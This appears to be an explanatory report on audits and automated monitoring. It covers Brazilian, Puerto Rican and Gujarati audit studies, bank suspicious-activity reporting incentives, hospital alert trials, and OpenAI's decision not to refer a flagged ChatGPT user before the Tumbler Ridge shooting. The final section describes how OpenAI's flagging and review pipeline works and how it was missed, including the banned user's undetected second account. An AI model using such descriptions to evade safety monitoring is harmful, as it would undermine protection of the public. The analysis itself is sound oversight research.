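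*Does Exposing Corrupt Politicians Reduce Corruption?* (Bobonis and Cámara Fuertes, 2009) describes how the government of Puerto Rico has routinely audited its municipalities since the 1950s, published the findings and sent them to the media. The government does not use a lottery to decide which municipality to audit next, so the evidence is weaker than Brazil's. But some reports come out shortly before an election and others after it, so the two groups can be compared.

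Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe (2016), in *Monitoring Corruptible Politicians*, found considerably less corruption in municipalities whose audits came before an election. Mayors there were more likely to be re-elected, but the improvement had disappeared by the next audit. Voters had apparently rewarded mayors who behaved well only while a report was due.

Mayors in Brazil found it harder to behave honestly only when an audit was due, because they could not tell when the next one would come. The comptroller's office held as many as seven lotteries in some years and only one in others. This may explain why the effect of a Brazilian audit was still visible in a later one, but the two programmes differ in other ways, including how often mayors went to court.

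The two places also differ in how audits affected neighbouring towns. *Externalities in Politicians Malfeasance* (2023) found that in Puerto Rico, reported corruption by mayors and vice-mayors was 51% higher where two-thirds of the neighbouring municipalities had had a timely audit. In Brazil, neighbours' audits reduced corruption. A Brazilian mayor who hears about a neighbouring town's audit learns that the auditors are active, but Puerto Rico's audits follow a routine schedule, so a mayor there learns little about their own risk. That might explain why corruption didn't fall in Puerto Rico, but it doesn't explain why it rose.

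### Auditors paid by the factories they audit

In the Indian state of Gujarat, the most polluting factories must have an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits three times, measures the pollution in the factory's air and waste water, and reports to the factory and to the state's pollution control board. Auditors can't order a factory to do anything, but the board can close it or have its electricity cut off.

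In the audit system studied in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), factories chose and paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote that the audited party hired its auditor directly in every audit market they knew of. The same conflict of interest arises in company accounts and credit ratings, and when AI companies choose their own outside reviewers.

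Gujarat had rules meant to keep auditors honest. The board recertified audit teams every two years, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. An auditor caught filing false reports could lose the right to work. But factories paid an average of about $480 for an audit, while doing one properly at a typical textile plant cost about $800. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

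The board thought the reports were too inaccurate to use and did little more than glance at them as a formality. Factory owners sued to have the audits abolished, arguing that the board never followed up on them, but they lost. Because the board paid so little attention to the reports, auditors had little reason to make them accurate.

Duflo and colleagues changed the system for about half of 473 factories, chosen by lot, and left it alone for the rest. They made four changes:

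- **Random assignment.** Under the old system a factory could look for a lenient auditor and drop one who reported the truth, so leniency brought in business. Now the researchers assigned an auditor by lottery and the factory had to accept that auditor. A reputation for leniency no longer won clients.
- **Pay from a central pool.** Every auditor received the same fee, about $900, from a fund that the factories didn't control. The fee didn't depend on the result, and it was high enough to pay for real measurements.
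- **Re-checks.** Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. An auditor who invented a number now risked discovery, and would want a larger bribe for taking that risk. The colleges weren't allowed to audit these factories themselves, so they had no business to win by being lenient.
- **A bonus for accuracy.** In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned about $1,050 per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned $700. Average pay stayed the same, but honesty now paid more than guesswork.

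The higher fee, the re-checks and the random assignment would each have been weaker without the others. If nobody re-checked the readings, an auditor could have taken the higher fee and still invented them. Re-checks alone would have left auditors dependent on factories for next year's work. Random assignment at the old fee would have sent auditors to factories they couldn't afford to measure.

### What happened to the readings and the pollution

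The old reports had an obvious pattern. For particulates, a form of air pollution, auditors put most factories just inside the legal limit, where the reading would attract little attention. They recorded only 7% of factories as over the limit, while the re-checks found 59%. The new system made the reports considerably more truthful, though some false readings remained:

| Particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | Old system | New system |
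|---|---|---|
| In auditors' reports | 73% | 39% |
| In re-checks | 19% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit under the old system and about 5% under the new one.

Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more violations at the factories assigned to them than at the factories that had hired them, so better auditors were not the reason for the difference. The firms underreported violations because of how the market worked, so replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones might not have helped for long.

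Factories also responded to the new system by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of factories in the old system. For organic waste in water, a fall of that size would be roughly 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the legal limit of 30. But a few extremely dirty factories in the old system account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution.

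The dirtiest fifth or so of factories made nearly all the reductions in pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the board punished violations. Closure warnings and power cuts made up under 10% of its responses to readings less than one and a half times the limit, but over 70% of its responses to readings more than ten times the limit. A factory slightly over the limit could expect a letter, so an honest audit gave it little reason to spend money on filters.

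All the factories in the new system faced more honest auditors, but mainly those likely to suffer a serious penalty cut their pollution. Of all the evidence in these studies, this comparison comes closest to separating the effect of a truthful report alone from that of a truthful report backed by the threat of a penalty. It doesn't fully separate them, because the factories most likely to be penalized were also the dirtiest, so they had the most pollution to remove and may have been able to remove it more cheaply.

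Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 per factory against costs of $1,300. They tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. The pollution that auditors reported jumped when the bonus began, which is some separate evidence that the bonus had an effect. But the bonus began at all the treated factories at once, so something else that changed that year could have contributed.

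Re-checking also has the weakness that someone has to check the re-checkers. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that over a longer period the colleges might begin to collude with the auditors. Paying the colleges from a central pool would not prevent that if auditors could find out who would re-check their work and offer them money.

### More inspections without more penalties

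While the audit experiment was running, the same researchers tested whether the board could reduce pollution by sending its own inspectors more often. They raised inspections to the official minimum at a random set of factories. According to an early version of *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, those factories were more than twice as likely to be inspected and to be cited for breaking the rules. But the board did not find additional extreme polluters, meaning those at five or more times the limit, or impose costly penalties more often.

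Despite this extra activity, the factories complied only slightly better than before. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, blame poor targeting, because random visits mostly went to factories that the board wasn't going to punish severely. When the board chose which factories to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimated from a simulation that inspections chosen by the board reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. They still thought the board knew too little about which factories were polluting.

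This is consistent with the case for choosing auditors at random. Random assignment stops a factory from picking a lenient auditor, but an inspector who already suspects a factory shouldn't have to wait for it to be selected at random. Random visits are still useful for estimating how much pollution the board fails to suspect, and for making sure that no factory can count on avoiding inspection.

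The experiments give good evidence that audits can reduce theft and pollution, and that an auditor's honesty depends heavily on who chooses, pays and checks the auditor. They give less evidence about what a report can do when no punishment could follow. Brazil's auditors sent their findings to prosecutors, Gujarat's sent theirs to a board that could cut off a factory's electricity, and in Indonesia, where prosecution was unlikely, village heads could still lose elections. To isolate the effect of the report, researchers would have to give every factory the same honest audit and randomly choose which ones the regulator could punish. None of these experiments did that, and a regulator might reasonably refuse to exempt half its worst polluters from punishment.

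## Automated alarms in banks and hospitals

Gujarat's auditors reported too little because the factories paid them. American banks have an incentive to report too much, because the government fines them for failing to report a suspicious customer but not for reporting an innocent one. Their software raises far more alarms than investigators can follow up. Hospital software that warns doctors about their patients has a similar problem, even without such fines.

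### Suspicious activity reports

American banks, stockbrokers, casinos, money transfer firms and mutual funds must watch their customers' transactions for signs of crime. According to GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024), a firm must file a suspicious activity report if a transaction of at least $5,000 ($2,000 for money transfer firms) appears to involve criminal money or an attempt to evade the reporting rules. It must also report a transaction that has no apparent lawful purpose, or is unusual for that customer, if it knows of no reasonable explanation. A typical warning sign is a series of cash deposits just below $10,000, because banks must report all cash transactions above that amount.

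In a large bank, software raises alerts and staff decide which ones to report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau that gives investigators access to the reports. Firms filed 4.8 million reports in fiscal 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives a lower count of 4.1 million for calendar 2025, of which banks, savings associations and credit unions filed 2.2 million.

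Failing to file a report can be very expensive. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN imposed three penalties totalling more than $1.3 billion for breaches of the anti-money-laundering rules, by far the largest on TD Bank.

Nobody knows what share of banks' suspicious activity reports investigators use. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that law enforcement agencies usually don't record whether a report was useful, so FinCEN can't tell banks which ones helped. The best-known estimate comes from *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey of banks by their own lobby group, the Bank Policy Institute. In 2017 the banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed 640,000 reports, or one for every 25 alerts. The banks that kept records received follow-up inquiries from investigators on a median of 4% of their reports. If that rate held for all the banks surveyed, between one and two alerts in every thousand led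 to an inquiry.

The 4% figure is old and probably too low as a measure of use, since an investigator can read a report without contacting the bank. Investigators also use the reports as an archive. They and other officials searched FinCEN's database, which includes cash reports, more than 63.9 million times in fiscal 2025. Of the cases that the tax authority's criminal investigators opened that year, only 11.7% began with a filing from a bank or other firm, but 88.6% had at least one filing about the main suspect. A report that nobody read when it arrived may still help years later, once investigators have a name to search for. Reports seem to alert investigators to unknown criminals much less often.

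### The crying wolf model

In *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, Takáts (2006) analysed how fines affect the value of banks' reports. In his model, a bank can pay to check a transaction, and the check imperfectly indicates whether the transaction is money laundering. The bank then decides whether to report it. The government sees whether the bank filed a report, but not how suspicious the bank was. It chooses how hard to investigate and fines the bank if it uncovers laundering that the bank didn't report. A false alarm has no consequence for the bank except the work of filing it.

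The bank will stay silent about a transaction that looks clean only if

β₀ · I₀ · F ≤ c.

Here β₀ is the chance that a clean-looking transaction is actually laundering, I₀ is the chance that the government uncovers unreported laundering, F is the fine and c is the cost of filing a report. The left side is the bank's expected fine for not reporting. If F is high enough, filing is cheaper than not filing, even for a transaction that the bank thinks is almost certainly innocent.

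A hypothetical example shows how this destroys information. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 transactions are laundering, and that the bank's check is right 90% of the time. The check will mark 1,080 transactions as suspicious, 90 of them correctly. The other 8,920 will look clean, but ten of them are laundering. Suppose also that a check costs $5, a report costs $50, and the government uncovers 1% of the laundering that the bank doesn't report.

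The expected fine for silence about a clean-looking transaction is then F/89,200. A fine of $1 million makes silence cost about $11, so the bank doesn't file. A fine of $10 million makes it cost about $112, so the bank files a report on every customer. In the model, the government's best effort is proportional to the chance that a transaction is laundering, which gives these results:

| Fine for missed laundering | What the bank does | Chance that a reported transaction is laundering | Share of laundering prosecuted |
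|---|---|---|---|
| None | Checks nothing, reports nothing | No reports | 9% |
| About $116,000 to $4.5 million | Checks, then reports what looks suspicious | 1 in 12 | 67% |
| Above $4.5 million | Checks, then reports everything | 1 in 100 | 9% |

With the highest fines, the government prosecutes no more laundering than it would with no fines, and society is worse off because the bank has paid for 10,000 checks and 10,000 useless reports.

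Takáts found American data that fitted the model. FinCEN's fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Banks' yearly filings grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year after 2001, but money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. He acknowledged that the evidence is weak, because records of fines are scattered and nobody can measure laundering precisely. The September 2001 attacks also changed investigators' priorities in the middle of the period.

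### Making false alarms cost something

Takáts's main remedy was to lower the fines. He also suggested promising banks with a good reporting record a period without fines, and charging a fee for each report. The fee would discourage needless reports, which make the others less informative. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole, since the fee is not meant to raise revenue.

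He also concluded that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. The government investigates more harmful crimes more thoroughly, so a bank that fails to report is more likely to be caught, and the same fine gives it a stronger incentive to report. Raising fines at the same time, as the United States did after 2001, would push banks further towards reporting everything.

The remedy works only if the fine falls within a range that nobody can observe. If the fine is too low, the bank stops checking. A reporting fee could also deter a small bank from passing on a justified suspicion. The model assumes that banks are honest informants, but a bank that profits from launderers might treat a modest fine as a business expense. The model also lets a bank say only yes or no, while real reports include a written account of the suspicion. An investigator can use these accounts to tell strong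 reports from weak ones, but only by reading or sorting them.

Twenty years later, the Treasury has come to agree with much of the diagnosis. In September 2025 its under secretary for financial intelligence said that regulatory pressure had produced more and more reports of little use (Hurley, 2025, *Remarks by Under Secretary for Terrorism and Financial Intelligence John K. Hurley*). He wanted examiners to judge banks both on how well they gave investigators what they needed and on how rarely they missed things they should have caught. Judging banks on both would give them a reason to avoid false alarms, which the fines alone do not provide.

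In October 2025 FinCEN told banks that cash transactions near the $10,000 reporting threshold don't by themselves require a suspicious activity report, and that banks need not document a decision not to file. A bank that has to explain each such decision in writing may find it easier to file. Court (2026), in *Testimony of John Court*, welcomed the guidance on behalf of the Bank Policy Institute but warned that it would help only if examiners followed it. He told Congress that examiners aren't allowed to know how investigators use the reports, so they can see a bank's paperwork errors but not the value of its work. The big banks he represents would save money under lighter rules, but the Treasury has made a similar complaint about examiners.

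Regulators proposed further changes in April and July 2026 that would concentrate enforcement on "significant or systemic" failures rather than isolated or technical ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly (2026 Q3)* (2026). This resembles Takáts's lower fines, since a bank would have less to fear from a single missed report. Filings still rose by 8% in calendar 2025, but the October guidance came too late to have had much effect on that figure.

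AI may have the opposite effect. Thomson Reuters expects AI agents to produce a surge in suspicious activity reports without necessarily making them more useful. In the model's example above, if automation cuts the cost of a report from $50 to $5, the fine at which the bank reports everything falls from $4.5 million to about $450,000. Under the same law, a $1 million fine that used to produce selective reports would now lead the bank to report everything.

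### When bad events are rare

Reviewers can also be overwhelmed when nobody files reports defensively. If bad events are rare, even a small error rate on harmless events produces many more false alarms than real ones.

Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 events are bad. Monitor A catches 90% of the bad events and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Monitor B catches 70% and wrongly flags 0.1%. Reviewers have time to read 1,000 flags, which they pick at random.

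| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases flagged | 90 | 70 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | About 1,000 |
| Total flags | 10,089 | About 1,070 |
| Share of flags that are real | 0.9% | 6.5% |
| Real cases found in 1,000 random flags | About 9 | About 65 |

A misses fewer bad events than B, but reviewers using A find only about a seventh as many as reviewers using B. If they had time to read all 10,089 flags, A would be the better monitor. An operator should therefore consider how many flags reviewers can read as well as how the software performs. OpenAI faced a similar choice when it decided how serious a threat had to be before staff referred a ChatGPT user to the police.

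Ranking the flags by seriousness can change the answer. Suppose ten of the 100 bad events are serious, each monitor catches serious and lesser events alike at its usual rate, and the software can tell how serious each flagged event would be if it were real. A tenth of the flags, true or false, concern serious events, and reviewers start with those. With A, they will spend all their time on about 1,000 of these flags and find nearly all nine of the serious events it caught. With B, they will get through all 107, find seven serious events, and have time to find about 58 lesser ones.

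| How reviewers choose 1,000 flags | Real cases found with A | Real cases found with B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 9, of which 1 grave | 65, of which 6 or 7 grave |
| Gravest first | 9, all grave | 65, of which 7 grave |
| Likeliest first, with a perfect ranking | 90, of which 9 grave | 70, of which 7 grave |

When reviewers check the gravest flags first, A is better only if finding two more grave cases matters more than missing 58 lesser ones. That may be true if the grave cases are planned killings and the lesser ones are spam.

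Ranking by likelihood helps A much more. The ranking doesn't have to be perfect, because reviewers will find all 90 real cases if those cases are anywhere in the top 1,000 flags. But it has to use information that the monitor's threshold doesn't. If B is simply A with a stricter threshold, B's flags are the top 1,070 of A's, and reading A's top 1,000 will find no more than 70 real cases, the same as B. A's looser threshold then does no harm if reviewers read from the top, but it won't help until they have time to read further down.

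Investigators who receive bank reports already have to sort them quickly. "If everything is important, then nothing is important," an American tax investigator said in an article republished by Mondaq. But reviewers who read only the highest-ranked flags never learn which flags were wrongly ranked low. Reading a small random sample of the low-ranked flags would show them such errors.

### Alerts that doctors dismiss

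Hospital software interrupts doctors with warnings about allergies, dangerous drug combinations and abnormal test results, but doctors dismiss most of these warnings. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a 2025 review, cites research in which doctors overrode a median of 87% of drug interaction warnings, with a range of 49% to 96% depending on the hospital system.

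It also describes a medical centre whose new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission. Reviewers later judged 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it, cutting the number of alerts by three-quarters, and doctors accepted the new version more readily. Doctors who see frequent false alarms can get into the habit of dismissing them, and may then dismiss a warning that matters, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026).

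Overriding an alert can be reasonable. In a 2025 study of blood-pressure alerts for patients with kidney disease, *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors overrode 59.6% of 1,243 alerts. Their most common reason was that they planned to measure the blood pressure again, which is a sensible response to one high reading.

Doctors were more receptive to a narrower kind of warning, about patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. They accepted 1,479 of 2,361 such alerts, or 63%, according to *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*. They accepted 96% of the alerts when the patient had not taken a painkiller of this type before, but only 40% when the patient had, probably because they reasoned that a patient who had already tolerated the drug could take it again. Software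 that took this history into account might have spared them hundreds of interruptions, although tolerating a drug once doesn't prove that it is safe.

### The kidney-injury trial

Acceptance rates don't show whether alerts help patients. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested whether they do in a randomised trial at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that affects about 15% of hospital patients. It seems ideal for an automated alarm because it has no symptoms of its own and fewer than half of cases appear in the patient's record.

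The software detected the injury from blood tests and assigned 6,030 adult patients at random to two groups. For 3,059 of them, a pop-up appeared whenever a member of staff who could order treatment opened the patient's record. Staff could use it to add the diagnosis or open a list of suitable tests. Those who marked that they agreed or disagreed with the diagnosis didn't see the alert again for 48 hours. For the other 2,971 patients, the software recorded when it would have raised an alert but showed nothing. It generated 226,316 alerts, including the silent ones, or about 38 per patient.

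The main outcome was getting worse, needing dialysis or dying within 14 days, which happened to 21.3% of patients with the alerts and 20.9% without them, a difference well within chance. The alerts slightly changed what staff did. Staff recorded the injury for 70% of patients with the alerts and 63% without them, and ordered intravenous fluids within a day for 38.4% and 34.8%, respectively.

At the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died within 14 days, compared with 8.6% of the others (59 deaths against 33, in groups of almost equal size). The four teaching hospitals had no such increase. The changes in care that Wilson and colleagues measured did not appear to explain the extra deaths.

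These deaths deserve attention but don't prove that the alerts killed anyone. Wilson and colleagues had planned to compare hospitals, but they divided them into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results. The two non-teaching hospitals had 765 of the 6,030 patients, and a trial with many comparisons will probably produce some striking differences by chance. Still, the hospitals had considered the pop-up harmless enough to test without asking patients for consent. An alert can prompt unnecessary treatment or distract staff, so its safety needs testing too.

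The same staff often treated patients in both groups and may have learned from the alerts to look for kidney injury in everyone, which would have hidden some of the benefit. *Effects of nationwide alerting for acute kidney injury* (Xie, Geldsetzer and colleagues, 2025) used a different method in Wales, where the software raises most of its alerts when a blood marker has risen by 50%. It compared patients just above and just below that threshold, who should be almost identical apart from the alert. The alerts had no detectable effect on deaths or hospital admissions, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit or harm.

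Seven of the eight Welsh health boards only added a line of text to the test result. In the eighth, the laboratory phoned a member of the patient's clinical team and told them to complete a checklist of care. Xie and colleagues found similar results for both methods, so the problem was probably not just that doctors had overlooked on-screen messages.

### Alerts that helped

Some studies of kidney alerts have found benefits. In *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024) combined 13 studies with a total of 41,837 patients. Alerts did not lower the risk of death, but patients' kidney injuries were less likely to get worse. Doctors also consulted kidney specialists more often and prescribed fewer painkillers that can damage the kidneys. In a trial across five British hospitals, patients went home sooner after the hospitals introduced alerts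 along with a care checklist and staff training, but the death rate did not fall.

Adding a checklist to an alert doesn't always improve patients' outcomes. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of this combination in 2,208 patients. Doctors diagnosed more kidney injuries and intervened more often, but the patients did no better.

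The results are more encouraging for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Digital innovation in healthcare* (2025) examined records of 718,000 patients at four English hospital groups. Three of the groups had introduced sepsis screening, one of them on paper. After adjustment for existing trends, deaths fell in two of those three. This wasn't a randomised trial, so other improvements at those hospitals may have contributed.

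A randomised trial on 45 hospital wards gives stronger evidence. Under its protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, the software at first recorded alerts on every ward without showing them to staff. Every two months, five more randomly chosen wards began to receive them. Each alert went to the bedside nurse, the nurse in charge and the medical team, and both the bedside nurse and a doctor had to acknowledge it. Yaseen Arabi and colleagues reported in December 2024 that, among about 60,000 patients, the adjusted risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower when the alerts were on.

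The required acknowledgement may have helped, and so may switching on whole wards, which gave nurses and doctors a shared routine. But the Welsh telephone calls also demanded attention and did not save lives. A more likely explanation is that staff can do more about sepsis, since prompt antibiotics treat the infection that causes it. Acute kidney injury has many causes and no proven general treatment, so a doctor who takes the alert seriously may still not know what to do next.

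## A flagged ChatGPT account and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's software had flagged the killer's ChatGPT account for violent content. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. Most bank and hospital alerts get little attention, but about a dozen OpenAI employees reportedly discussed what to do about this flag.

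### From the flag to the ban

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles such flags. Software scans for signs that a user may be planning violence. Trained reviewers read the flagged conversation in context, and they can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation. If that investigation finds an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police. OpenAI published this account after the shooting, but its *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) had set out the main steps the previous August.

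The company's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), explained how it handled this flag in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. After the software detected the account in June 2025, reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the case to the police. OpenAI banned the account for breaking the rules but made no referral, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

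OpenAI banned the user quickly and without needing anyone else's agreement, but the ban did nothing about the danger the user might pose to other people. The user also opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for recognising returning banned users missed. The company found it only after the police had released the killer's name. A ban can therefore leave a monitor worse informed, because if the software doesn't recognise a returning user, reviewers will assess any new warning sign without knowing about the earlier ones.

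OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the attack, as a police spokesman confirmed in *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

### Who decided not to call the police

In the letter, O'Leary mentions no disagreement inside the company, but The Wall Street Journal reported one, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. About a dozen employees discussed the conversations. Some saw them as a sign of possible real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, but the managers decided against it.

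Victims and their families have sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reported on 30 complaints filed in September by people who were present at the shooting. These plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the RCMP, but that the public relations and public policy team, headed by former political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled them. One complaint alleges that Lehane or someone under him made the decision and that Altman ratified it, but it does so "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but can't yet prove.

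OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision. He said the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that political and public relations considerations play no part. In the remarks Bond quotes, Kwon did not say whether the investigators had recommended a referral or who had turned it down.

If the Journal's account is right, the employees who wanted to call the police could only recommend it, like any report-only body. They also had less protection than most of the watchdogs in earlier sections. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that they had an equivalent of an inspector general's seven-day letter, or that they could take a disagreement to anyone outside the company.

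### The threshold

The attack came eight months after the flag, so OpenAI may have applied its rule correctly. Under a rule that requires imminent danger, the company does not report a dangerous user who is still months away from violence. The rule also required evidence of planning, which was hard to find because reviewers could see only what the user had chosen to type.

In her letter, O'Leary addresses the second difficulty more directly than the first. She writes that OpenAI has made its criteria for referring accounts to police more flexible, because a user may not mention the target, means and timing of an attack. Experts in mental health and behaviour now help with difficult cases. The risk must still be imminent and credible. OpenAI banned the account under the old criteria without referring it to police, but O'Leary says it "would refer" the account under the new ones if it discovered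 it today.

OpenAI made that statement two days after Canadian ministers questioned its representatives in Ottawa, when everyone already knew what the user had gone on to do. A fairer test would be to mix this case with a few hundred similar ones, have reviewers judge them without knowing the outcomes, and count how many they refer.

O'Leary wrote in the letter that OpenAI had begun working with outside experts on its criteria "several months ago", which would be before the shooting. The Canadian broadcaster Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect and got no answer. If OpenAI had already relaxed its criteria by the winter, it could have reread the cases that had narrowly missed the old threshold, including this one. Solomon later said that the company had agreed to check its old flags against the new standard and pass any that met it to the RCMP. A spokesperson did not specifically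 confirm this, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.

O'Leary also promised a direct point of contact for the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the software's flagging thresholds. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the changes "cold comfort" to those affected, The Logic reported.

### How sure should a company be?

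One way to set a threshold for referrals is to compare the harm of reporting with the harm of silence. Let p be the chance that a flagged user will attack someone, s the chance that a referral would prevent the attack, L the harm the attack would do, and C the harm done by reporting someone who was never going to attack. A referral does more good than harm on average if

p·s·L > (1 − p)·C.

Suppose that an attack is 10,000 times as harmful as a mistaken police visit, and that the police would prevent one attack in five. OpenAI should refer anyone with more than about a one in 2,000 chance of attacking, which is a far lower threshold than the word "credible" suggests. But if the company referred people whose risk was exactly one in 2,000, the police would visit about 10,000 people for every attack they prevented.

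The main argument for a high threshold is that C is larger than it looks. A mistaken police visit can frighten a family, leave someone with a police record or, if armed officers misjudge the situation, end in a death. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, warned that low standards would expose users to police investigations "or worse" and would encourage companies to watch their users more closely. He also doubted that a duty to report users could be limited to chatbots, since technology companies carry people's emails and text messages too. People troubled by violent thoughts might stop discussing them with anyone if they expected to be reported to the police. OpenAI gave privacy as its reason for not referring users who threatened only to harm themselves.

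Many users shared these worries before the shooting. Al-Sibai, a writer for Futurism, wrote that people were "incensed" when OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it might report threats to the police. Six months later, after the shooting, critics complained that OpenAI had reported too little.

The number of referrals also matters because ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users. If one in 10,000 of 500 million users wrote something alarming in a year, that would be 50,000 people. Some would be writing fiction, joking or briefly angry. If OpenAI reported them all, police would have to work out which ones were dangerous, and they know less than OpenAI about how people talk to chatbots.

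But the police know things that OpenAI doesn't. The Tumbler Ridge killer had a history of mental health contacts with the police, according to the newspaper The Republic. OpenAI's reviewers had only the conversations, while the local police had only their own records. Either might have looked inconclusive alone but alarming alongside the other. This is a good argument for a lower threshold, because a company may never see the evidence it would need to be sure.

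The same history makes it harder to know what a referral would have achieved. The police already knew of the user and had not prevented the attack. A report from OpenAI might have led them to look again, or they might have visited, found no grounds to act and left. In the formula, s could be anywhere from a few per cent to more than half. If s were 2% and the other numbers stayed the same, the threshold would rise to about one in 200.

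Whoever sets the threshold also has their own interests. Most of C falls on users and the police, and most of L on strangers. The company has its own concerns, such as losing customers who feel spied on or appearing in the news after an attack. Before February 2026 those concerns gave OpenAI a reason to report rarely, and they now give it a reason to report often, but neither reason has much to do with where the threshold should be.

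The B.C. government (2026) has asked Ottawa for Canada-wide rules on when AI companies must report a risk, and Solomon did not rule out legislation, according to Global News' *AI minister wants more clarity on OpenAI’s changes after Tumbler Ridge*. The experience of American banks suggests that a law punishing only missed reports would lead companies to file many needless ones. The lawsuits against OpenAI already encourage needless reports, since nobody is suing the company for reporting a harmless person.

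### What outsiders could learn

No Canadian authority could have questioned the decision in June 2025, because none knew about it. Owen and Hayes, in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, point out that Canada was the only G7 country with neither a digital safety regulator nor an online harms law. They want a regulator to oversee chatbots, and they want companies to be required to assess their products' risks and publish plans for reducing them. They are wary of starting with a duty to report users, which they think would raise constitutional and privacy problems without addressing how chatbots are designed. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining the safety systems "are the same people who make money from it".

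Geist, who opposes lower thresholds, would also require companies to publish their standards for escalating cases and to report each year how many users they refer to the authorities. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell how much the new criteria changed. Geist would have little to fear if referrals rose from, say, ten a month to 20, but much more if they rose to 20,000. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page reports 126,597 child-safety reports to an American clearing house in the first half of 2026 and 28 emergency requests from governments for user data. It gives no number for referrals to the police over violence, although O'Leary had promised work on "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement".

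After the shooting, the office of British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI for details of its policies, its practices and ChatGPT's interactions with the killer. OpenAI did not comply, so the office opened an investigation in June 2026 and in September ordered the company to produce the documents, according to La Presse Canadienne's *OpenAI conteste une décision concernant la tuerie de Tumbler Ridge* (2026). On 27 October, the office announced that OpenAI had asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order. The investigation concerns how ChatGPT used personal information in its answers and whether those answers might influence behaviour, so it may never establish why OpenAI did not call the police. The commissioner can issue orders, which most ombudsmen can't, but eight months after the shooting the office was still arguing over access to documents.

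The provincial government also asked for the chat records and did not get them. On 21 September it sued OpenAI and Altman in a federal court in San Francisco. According to Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026), the province alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended a referral, that the company's leaders refused, and that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". It wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. No court has tested these allegations. The province bases its claim that leaders overruled the safety team on the whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). The lawsuit therefore adds no independent evidence on that point.

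OpenAI said in response to the province's suit that it remained committed to working with governments and the police. A week earlier, it had asked the court to dismiss dozens of the victims' claims, arguing that they should be heard in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are.

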